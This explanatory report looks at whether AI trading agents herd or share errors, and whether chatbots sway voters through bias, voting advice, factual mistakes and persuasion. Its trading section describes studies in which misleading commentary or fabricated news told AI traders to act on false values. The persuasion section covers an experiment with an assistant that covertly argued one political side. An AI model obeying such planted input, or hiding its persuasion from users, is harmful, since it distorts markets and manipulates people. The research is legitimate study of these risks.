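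In 2026, the Bank of England continued to warn about trading agents, which are AI systems that place orders themselves. In June, its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that these agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison, and that they may require new regulation (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). One possible remedy is a kill switch that shuts down trading (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall of the bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information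 (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

Traders who make the same trades may be herding in the strict sense, by copying others despite what their own information suggests, or they may be making the same mistake independently. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

### A trading game for professionals and models

Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, tested AI models for strict herding by repeating a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino. In the original, 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary share in groups of eight. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

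The share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see the price and all earlier trades. In every round, the traders state what they would do if their signal were good and if it were bad. A computer then picks one of them to trade, and a market maker adjusts the price.

Asking traders what they would do on a good signal and on a bad one separates the influence of private information from that of the crowd. Traders who would buy on the good signal and sell on the bad one are using their own information, while those who would buy on either signal after a run of purchases are herding.

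In one version of the game, everyone knows that there is news about the share. After one purchase, the market maker raises the price to 70. A trader with a bad signal should then value the share at 50 and sell, because the bad signal cancels out the good signal behind the purchase. Herding is never profitable in this version because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed.

In the other version, the market maker doesn't know whether there is any news and assumes that each trade has only a 14% chance of coming from an informed trader. Traders with a signal know that there is news and that 95% of the others are informed too. After two purchases, the price has risen only to about 58, but by the experiment's formulas even a trader with a bad signal should value the share at about 69, and so should buy.

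| Decision (% of all decisions) | People, news certain | Models, news certain | People, news in doubt | Models, news in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Same trade on either signal, with the crowd (herding) | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Same trade on either signal, against the crowd | 8.9 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
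| Same trade on either signal, no majority to follow | 5.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| No trade on either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of own signal | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The models never herded, and people herded only occasionally. Hansen and Lee estimated the human rate by simulation because the 2009 study did not report it in this form.

When the news was in doubt, however, refusing to herd was often a mistake. Herding was the more profitable choice in 36.6% of the models' decisions. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases, one sale and one round without a trade. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the share was worth 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one, so it would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. If it had taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the share at 96 on a good signal and 83 on a bad one, and bought either way.

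In about 63% of their written explanations, the models relied only on their own signal. This also explains why some models traded against the crowd when the news was certain. Once the price passes 70, a model that ignores earlier trades values the share below its price even after a good signal, so it sells.

So the models avoided herding largely because they neglected what other traders knew. This could still make market prices more accurate. In Hansen and Lee's simulations of 100 trading rounds, prices approached the true value faster when traders behaved like the models than when they behaved like the professionals.

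### Herding for profit

A firm that used such a model for trading would want to correct this neglect. Telling the model to act as a professional trader who maximizes profits made little difference. The models changed their behaviour when Hansen and Lee told them exactly when herding was the best choice. When the news was in doubt, they then herded in 47.4% of decisions, and only when it was profitable. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency, even though they also made a few unprofitable trades against the crowd.

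Profitable herding made most simulated markets more accurate but a few very wrong. After 100 rounds, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in three-quarters of the markets. In the worst one, it was off by 99.99, nearly the largest possible error for a share worth either 0 or 100. These rare failures matter more to a regulator than the typical improvement, and they happen when the first few signals are wrong and later traders follow them, as in the cascades described earlier.

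Firms could not easily give their models the same guidance. The researchers could calculate when herding was optimal because they had set the share of informed traders, but nobody knows that share in a real market. Hansen and Lee also expect the guidance to be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory.

### Everyone can be wrong without herding

In another test, Hansen and Lee changed only the colours of the signals, from white for good news and blue for bad to red for good and green for bad. Claude 3.5 then sold on good news and bought on bad news every time. Presumably it associated green with rising prices, despite the instructions. Copies of Claude 3.5 did not need to imitate one another to make this same mistake. Claude 3.7 traded much as before.

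The experiment also gave each trader a separate signal, which is its most important difference from a world where investors share assistants. Investors who ask the same assistant what an earnings report means may all get the same reading. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that using AI to interpret information could make traders' signals more alike and their trades more correlated as a result.

A calculation with their rules shows how much damage this could do. Suppose the share is worth 100 and five traders get their signal from one assistant, which misreads the news. All five receive a bad signal and sell. The market maker believes they have independent evidence, so each sale multiplies the odds that the share is worth 100 by 3/7:

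price = 100 × (3/7)⁵ / [1 + (3/7)⁵] ≈ 1.4

A single bad signal would justify a price of 30, but the price falls to 1.4 because the market maker counts one mistake five times. If the signals were independent, the chance of all five being wrong would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. With a shared assistant, it is 30%. Yet Hansen and Lee's test would classify all five traders as following their own signal, so the measured rate of herding would be zero.

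A market maker who knew that the five shared an assistant could treat their sales as one piece of evidence. The damage therefore depends partly on how well others in the market can see the overlap, which is hard to detect when conversations with assistants are private.

### When agreement helps and when it harms

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what happens when AI traders share information. They first gave seven models 64 market scenarios and split each model's order into two parts, its response to the gap between the share's price and true value, and everything else, such as its response to recent trends or analysts' opinions.

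This second part was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation. Averaging the orders of very many such models would reduce the variance of the second part by only about half, from 0.021 to 0.010.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models. Also, the second part of an order is not necessarily an error. Capable models may respond alike to an analyst's opinion because it contains useful information.

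Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share. After each round, they changed the price by this rule:

change in price = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

If the price impact is 2 and 50 traders together buy 25 more shares than they sell, the price rises by $1. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Each market contained copies of one model, traders who bought and sold at random, or a mixture of the two. The researchers measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

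Tracking error fell steadily as AI traders replaced random ones. The models could see a noisy estimate of the share's true value, so they bought when the price was below that estimate and sold when it was above. Because they agreed, they all pushed the price toward the true value. With only AI traders, the error was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini, the least capable of the three, had the lowest error because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between the price and the estimate.

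But random traders are easy to beat because they ignore value. Investors in real markets have no official estimate of what a share is worth.

The benefit disappeared when the researchers showed every AI trader the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. If the true value has just jumped to $120 and the price is still near $100, a trader who believes the comments values the share at about $90 and sells when they should buy.

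With the misleading commentary, tracking error rose with the share of AI traders. When all the traders were AIs, it was five to seven times as large as in the market of random traders. All of the AI traders' orders had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but now only 68% of Gemini's, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

This is close to a worst case because the false comments were unanimous, came with instructions to act on them, and reached every AI trader in every round. No trader had a better source or a reason to bet against the crowd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes a less extreme test in which a program wrote fake financial news and refined it to fool a trading agent. About 27% of the fake items changed the agent's trade.

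Mixing different models would offer little protection if they all believed the same false report. A well-timed kill switch would stop the misled traders, but in the simulation those same traders keep the price close to the true value under ordinary conditions.

Some of the similarity between traders came from how the simulation was set up. They all started with the same cash and shares, so they ran out of one or the other at about the same time. Real investors have different amounts of money and different reasons to sell.

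### Bubbles among traders who disagree

A shared error doesn't require traders to agree on a forecast. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran markets in which 20 copies of one model traded a share for 20 rounds. The share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 each round, with equal chances, and cash earned 5% interest. At the end, the researchers bought back all shares at a fixed price. This kept the true value constant:

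value = average dividend / interest rate = 0.7 / 0.05 = 14

The traders all knew the odds of each dividend, so none had private information about what the share was worth. In each round they submitted orders, and shares traded at the price that let the most change hands.

Averaged across the 14 models tested, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, as it often does when people play the same game. But the models differed greatly. The table shows the square root of the average squared distance between the price and 14.

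| Model used by all 20 traders | Typical pricing error |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |

The newer Llama and Gemini models in the table produced far smaller bubbles than the older ones, so conclusions about how "AI traders" behave may not hold for the next release.

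Copies of the same model still made different price forecasts, and they traded more when those forecasts were further apart. But they shared a tendency to expect recent price changes to continue. After a 10% rise, they typically added about six percentage points to their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds. As with the five people whose assistant dwelt on petrol prices, a shared bias pushed their forecasts in one direction but left plenty of disagreement.

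During bubbles, the traders more often wrote in their plans that the share was overpriced and that they intended to sell it before the price fell. They were betting on what others would do, but this is not herding in the strict sense, because they had no private information to set aside.

Mixing models sometimes made prices more accurate. A market split between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini priced the share much better than GPT-4o Mini did alone. But in some other pairings, the price was about as wrong as in a market run entirely by the worse model. Apparently the traders using the better model could not always hold the price down, and may have bought at inflated prices too.

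The bubbles also shrank when Ouyang and Sui told all the traders to focus on the share's true value instead of recent price trends, and grew when the instructions encouraged trend-chasing. The researchers suggest that regulators could require stabilizing instructions in commercial trading systems. Such instructions are much easier to follow in the experiment, where every trader can work out that the share is worth 14. In a real market, traders would have to estimate the true value, and similar models might make the same wrong estimate.

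### From simulations to real trading

There is some evidence that models share a bias towards buying in real markets. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily recommendations on 24 large US-listed companies, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. In 189 cases, all three recommended either buying or selling the same share on the same day. All three recommended buying in 97.0% of these cases in calm markets, and in 95.6% when the Nasdaq-100 had fallen over roughly the previous month.

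The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.03 independent models. Their majority recommendation was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for three independent models of the same accuracy. The high correlation follows almost automatically from the models' agreement, because when all three say "buy", they must all be right or all be wrong.

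Zhang's method probably overstates that agreement. The study leaves out "hold" recommendations, so a "buy" from Claude and a "hold" from Gemini on the same day do not count as a disagreement. For about three-quarters of DeepSeek's 746 buy or sell recommendations, at least one of the other models recommended neither.

The models also reacted differently from one another when the Nasdaq-100 fell 19.7% between 7 October and 20 November. Claude continued to recommend buying almost everything, while DeepSeek recommended selling much more often than before. This was only one sell-off, but it doesn't fit the idea that models would all tell their users to sell at once. A shared preference for buying could still push prices too high in good times if enough investors followed it.

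Ren and colleagues found conflicting evidence on herding. In Hansen and Lee's experiments, models mostly relied on their own information, but in another study they largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. Ren and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. They also describe a trading test in which models had distinct and stable styles, and another in which leading models often made different decisions when given the same information again. Such differences in style and inconsistent decisions would make trades less alike than we might expect from copies of one model.

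The simulations also cover only one share at a time, with no borrowed money and no people trading alongside the models. Borrowing could make a shared mistake worse, because falling prices force indebted investors to sell. People with other sources of information could make it milder by buying what the models had wrongly sold. Most users also decide for themselves whether to follow an assistant's advice, and the study of ChatGPT outages found no sign that ChatGPT had pushed retail investors to the same side of the market.

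The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure is a standard way for economists to gauge how similar investors' trades are. It takes the gap between the proportion of traders buying a particular share and the proportion buying across the whole market, then subtracts the average gap that chance would produce. If half of all traders are buyers in a given month, but eight of the ten who trade one share buy it, the gap is 0.30. Chance produces an average gap of about 0.12 with ten traders, so the measure is about 0.18.

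Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied this or any similar measure to AI agents trading in a live market. A high score would not show strict herding, because ten agents that had read the same report would score as highly as ten that had copied one another. To tell the two cases apart, a regulator would need many firms' records of what each agent had read, which model it ran on and which earlier trades it could see.

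## Do AI assistants pull voters towards the same opinions?

Votes are secret, whereas exchanges record investors' trades, so researchers mostly study assistants and voters separately. Some studies test whether assistants favour a party or policy, and others test whether people change their opinions after talking to an assistant. Assistants could favour one side without changing anyone's mind, or change many minds without making voters agree.

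### Do assistants favour one side?

Researchers usually test a model's politics with a questionnaire. They show the model statements such as "the government should raise taxes on the rich", record whether it agrees, and place the answers on a scale from left to right. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Rozado that found models leaned left after companies had tuned them.

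These scores depend on how researchers word the statements. PsyPost describes research in which models tended to answer "no" even when rewording a question made "yes" the equivalent answer. Suppose a model has no political leaning but answers "no" 70% of the time. If "no" is the left-wing answer to seven statements out of ten, the model will give left-wing answers 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If "no" is the left-wing answer to five out of ten, it will give them 50% of the time and show no lean.

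Questionnaires also force an assistant to choose an answer, but it may decline to choose for a voter. *LLMs as voting advice machines* measured how often 12 models recommended an American party. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Recommended Democrats (%) | Recommended Republicans (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3 | 0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
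| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek | 26.7 | 25.0 | 48.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.0 | 48.3 | 6.7 |

On average, the 12 models recommended the Democrats 25% of the time and the Republicans 24%, and declined to answer 51% of the time. They tended to decline unless a voter's views fitted one party very well. The even split partly reflects which voters' views the test included, but it shows that a model can lean one way on a questionnaire without giving one-sided voting advice.

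Refusals also depend on how hard a user pushes. In July 2026, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search products all declined to endorse a candidate, according to *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* by Evertune, a marketing firm that tracks what models write about brands. By November, NPR had pressed five chatbots and got lists of candidates to vote for from four of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

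### Advice on particular races

Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day before the midterms. Each question named a priority, such as limiting new oil drilling, and asked which candidate's record fitted it best. In 42% of cases, the four assistants did not all name the same candidate. If they never split between more than two candidates, a voter who switched from one of these assistants to another would have got a different name 21% to 28% of the time.

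The table compares the assistants' choices with the polls in five Senate races. Each figure is the leading candidate's margin over the other main candidate, in percentage points.

| Senate race | Polls | Assistants' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Democrat +1.2 | Republican +12 |
| Iowa | Republican +1.0 | Republican +11 |
| Maine | Democrat +0.7 | Republican +12 |
| Michigan | Democrat +1.8 | Democrat +4.6 |
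| Ohio | Democrat +4.6 | Democrat +23 |

The party the assistants favoured varied by state. Their three biggest leads went to Dan Sullivan in Alaska, Susan Collins in Maine and Sherrod Brown in Ohio, all of whom had long records in the Senate. It may be easier for models to match a priority to a politician who appears often in their training data, though five races are too few to be sure.

The comparison with polls is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the overall lead depends on which priorities the website asked about. A voter who wants less drilling should be given the name of the candidate who opposes it, and all four assistants gave the same name in one such question. An assistant could therefore answer every question correctly and still choose one candidate far more often than the polls would suggest.

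Assistants may differ in their political leanings. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) followed four assistants for two months. They agreed on which candidates were better on health care but differed on prices, and Grok leaned Republican. If Republicans prefer Grok and Democrats prefer its rivals, those leanings would keep the two groups' opinions from converging.

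AI advice can also cluster voters around more than one position. In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice before a national election and found that they recommended two parties far too often, the far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. Voters who followed that advice would have left the smaller parties for two opposing camps. They would have supported fewer parties but disagreed more deeply.

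It is too early to settle the argument over bias in AI answers about elections. Tiffany Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who were still developing statistical methods for judging these answers and were not ready to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

### A shared preference for existing policies

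Models can share a political bias that has little to do with left and right. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* asked GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. The models showed the same bias for both countries. The paper traces it to training text, which discusses the housing crisis and youth unemployment far more than pensions and health spending. Some models also barely adapted their budgets to the country.

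ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo found a more general bias toward the status quo. They wrote 24 dilemmas in which a policy had a benefit and a drawback. In one, wind turbines would pause while birds migrated, reducing the emissions savings by 1%. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each policy once as a new proposal and once as a rule already in force. Six chatbots answered all 4,800 versions.

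The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers, so switching assistants would have made little difference. The reported odds of a favourable answer were 7.5 times as high for existing policies. The two percentages imply odds about 4.5 times as high, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that controls for other differences between the cases.

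A tendency to answer "no" could explain part of this result. In the turbine example, the user asks either whether to introduce the pause or whether to repeal it, and "no" favours the existing situation both times. The models in the research PsyPost describes also preferred inaction in moral dilemmas, more strongly than people did.

If voters absorbed this preference, people in the same country would become more alike in supporting its current laws, but differences between countries with different laws would remain. However, the Waterloo study included no voters, and few people ask an assistant to decide a policy dilemma for them.

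### Shared mistakes about how to vote

A wrong answer about a registration deadline can keep someone from voting without changing their opinions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report the largest test of such answers before the midterms in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The test covered seven AI products and 63 close races, with questions copied word for word from Google's most common search suggestions.

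In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. If one voter in ten had relied on a single answer about voting logistics, about 0.6% of all voters would have received a misleading one. Many of them would probably have found the right information elsewhere.

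Error rates depended more on the assistant than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but also that the nonprofit got comparable results on Claude's website. Because the error rates differed so much, most of these errors were not shared by every assistant, unlike many of the wrong answers in the multiple-choice tests described earlier.

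Some errors in chatbots' voter guides had a common origin. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every American county. Many of the more than 3,000 guides contained mistakes from websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

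Overall error rates vary with what researchers count as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a May study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) gives a figure of nearly a third, but this includes incomplete answers. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers across all their questions.

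The seven products failed to answer 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Their sources also changed when the researchers asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates. The share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, and the share going to local news rose to 31%. So if one person asks about a candidate in a friendly way and another asks about the same candidate in a hostile way, they may read answers based on quite different pages.

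### What do assistants predict about the winner?

Evertune found in July that none of the six products it tested would forecast a winner, but users can get around this. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and Wheeler's own election model, and then name a winner for each chamber of Congress. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without the polls, six of the ten predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

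This was an informal test with one answer from each chatbot, but it shows how using the same web pages can lead models to agree when they otherwise would not have. The agreement was useful because the Democrats did win the Senate. If the polls had been badly wrong, all ten chatbots would probably have been wrong too.

Ten identical forecasts could in principle have removed much of the parties' disagreement over who would win the Senate. But confident partisans barely reacted to real polls in 2020, and they may treat a chatbot's summary of the polls the same way.

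### How far can one conversation move someone?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, then compare their opinions with those of people who discussed something else. The two best-known examples, both published in 2025, are *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and co-authors, *Nature*) and *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and co-authors, *Science*).

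In both studies, chatbots appeared to influence people mainly by giving them information. Hackenburg and co-authors found that long conversations full of information changed political attitudes most. According to CleanTechnica (2025), the chatbots in the *Nature* study focused on candidates' policies because this worked better than discussing their personalities, and chatbots lose about half of their persuasive effect when they argue without facts. False claims can also persuade people who don't check them.

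*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from four companies on two policy issues, including the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect when arguing for the liberal position, about one and a half times that of Grok 4, which had the smallest. Every model was much more persuasive arguing for the liberal position than against it. People on the two sides may have differed in how open they were to persuasion, so this does not show that the models argued harder for one side.

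The effects of persuasive AI chats last for some time but usually shrink. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) describes two earlier studies of conversations about climate change. In one, about 36% of the effect remained after a month, and in the other it had vanished within two weeks. If the effect in the first study halves at regular intervals, it does so roughly every 20 days, and a chat in late September would lose about three-quarters of its influence by an election in early November.

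The same paper criticizes the standard design because people outside experiments usually start their own conversations with chatbots. Participants who answer a question, listen to arguments for one side and then answer the same question again may also guess what the researchers hope to see. The experiments show what a chatbot can do once someone has agreed to discuss politics, but not how often such discussions happen.

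### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions much closer to everyday use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could import their preferences from the assistant they already used. They first spent four weeks getting used to the new one, and their trust in it rose slightly.

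The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

1. The hidden-persuasion group (1,422 people) used an assistant that argued briefly against their existing view of universal basic income when a conversation offered a natural opening. Universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone.
2. The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without this change.
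3. The open-persuasion group (632 people) also used the unchanged assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

This stage lasted eight weeks, from 5 August to 28 September 2026. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. They had consented to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, but the assistant did not tell them that it was arguing for a side.

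Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance of working. Most Americans have no firm opinion about it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and AI. But after five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen it mentioned at least once, but the assistant had raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

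| | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side the AI argued (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The hidden effect was only just statistically significant in a test for movement in one direction. The one-point change in the imaginary vote could easily be due to chance, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear effect and no sign of one building.

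The effect is small partly because many people never encountered the arguments. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who heard the assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for the people the arguments reached. That is still a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, so the rarity of the arguments explains a factor of about two in the gap, and something else explains the remaining factor of about five.

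Part of the remaining difference is due to the effect fading over time. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while someone in the hidden group might have heard the last argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening to discuss basic income in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of actually hearing the argument was 0.14, twice the overall figure. But these people were not a random group, and 0.14 is still well below 0.36.

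A separate test suggests how much of the gap fading could explain. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked everyone to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented it favourably to some participants. Those participants' attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. At that rate, the effect would halve about every four weeks. If everyone in the hidden-persuasion group had instead held one open conversation at a random point in the eight weeks, an effect of roughly 0.19 would have remained on average, down from the original 0.36, so fading alone cannot account for the gap.

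The arguments were also much weaker. In a typical conversation, the hidden assistant wrote 54 words of text mentioning basic income, compared with 212 for the open one. Repetition didn't make up for this. When participants were ranked by how many openings for persuasion their earlier chats suggested, the top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

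People in the hidden-persuasion group were still slightly more likely than the control group to find the assistant biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as other participants, but they were being paid to stay in the study. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully would risk losing customers. Outsiders could look for such a change by regularly sending the assistant the same questions.

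Velez and colleagues point out that an effect of this size could still matter in a close election. However, basic income was an easy subject for a hidden campaign. On their platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, while 0.3% concerned immigration and 0.04% concerned abortion. A hidden campaign on immigration or abortion would have far fewer chances to raise the subject, and users' opinions would be much firmer.

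A determined company could also go further than this experiment. It could train a model to be persuasive instead of only changing its instructions, or have it search biased sources. It could tilt answers on many subjects towards one party, although that would give auditors more to find.

### When does persuasion make people agree?

Whether persuasion makes people's opinions more alike depends on who moves in which direction. Suppose half of all voters rate a tax cut at 30 out of 100, the other half rate it at 70, and an assistant moves each person it persuades by four points.

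| What the assistant does | Opponents | Supporters | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Argues against each user's view | 34 | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Agrees with each user | 30 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Argues for the tax cut to everyone | 34 | 74 | 54 | 20 |

An assistant that argues against each voter's views brings the two sides closer together without changing the average opinion. One that agrees with everyone preserves their differences, or widens them if agreement makes people more extreme. One that pushes all voters equally towards one side leaves them as divided as before but moves the average, so it is the only one of the three that would help that side win.

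Velez and colleagues' assistant argued against each person's view, so persuading people would have reduced disagreement. Over the eight weeks, opponents of basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it and supporters moved 0.022 away from it, narrowing the gap between them by about 0.08. The hidden-persuasion group had 855 supporters and 468 opponents, so the two movements almost cancelled out and the average changed by less than 0.01.

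The open conversation had a much bigger effect on both measures. Supporters moved by 0.42 and opponents by 0.22, which narrowed the gap between them by 0.64. With the same mix of supporters and opponents, the conversation would also have lowered average support by about 0.19, because there were more supporters and they moved further. An assistant can therefore shift average opinion towards one side even if it argues equally hard against everyone.

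In this case it favoured the opponents of a government payment, but Chen and colleagues' models were more persuasive on the liberal side. The direction of any shift seems to depend on the issue and on who holds which opinion, so there is little basis for predicting that balanced debate with AI would move the public to the left or the right.

Ordinary assistants have no instructions to argue against their users. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models tended to side with the user's stated belief on several topics, including climate change and freedom of speech. An explicit instruction to support or challenge a view influenced the models much more than the user's belief did, so whoever writes the instructions has most of the control over which way an assistant persuades.

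The field experiment cannot show whether ordinary use makes opinions more alike, because its control group used an unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks and no group went without one. Comparing the groups would not reveal any change that ordinary answers caused in both. The closest evidence is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which short chats brought people with opposite leanings closer together. However, its participants discussed assigned tasks instead of asking their own questions over several months.

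### Voters who ask for advice

The eight-week experiment is also weak evidence about people who ask an assistant for help with their vote. The assistant in the experiment had to wait for an opening to mention basic income, while these voters raise the subject themselves and are ready to listen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a self-described liberal Democrat who asked Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of a member of the city council. The advice relied on both her aim and a judgement about how other people would vote.

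Conversations about voting are a tiny share of AI use. Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September, which Velez and colleagues cite, classified 0.51% as being about elections or voting and 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, as requests for a voting recommendation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* similarly reports that earlier in the year, about half a percent of conversations were about politics, and only 3% of those ended in advice.

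Use rises around elections, though. In states with primaries in May, the political share of conversations rose by about 20%. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans reported using AI to look up election information. By comparison, 21% of respondents in September's AP-NORC poll had used it, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. A voter may also need only one conversation, since they can ask about every race on the ballot at once.

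Advice could matter most in races that voters know little about. Nearly everyone knows the presidential candidates, but many people have no opinion on the candidates for judge or county treasurer. Suppose 10% of voters use an assistant to decide, and a quarter of them have no preference in a local race and accept the name it gives. Those voters make up 2.5% of the vote. If the assistant matches candidates to each person's priorities and these voters split evenly, its advice doesn't affect the margin. If it sends 60% of them to the better-known candidate, that candidate gains half a percentage point on the other. If it gives all of them the same name, that candidate gains 2.5 points, enough to decide many local elections.

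## Can AI forecasts change the outcomes they predict?

A forecast of an election can change the result by changing votes, and so affect its own accuracy. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this kind of effect made economic forecasting impossible. He thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that proved it wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

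### Can a published forecast still come true?

Two papers from 1954 replied to this kind of pessimism. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a poll may draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. All three researchers asked whether forecasters could allow for the public's reaction and still publish an accurate number.

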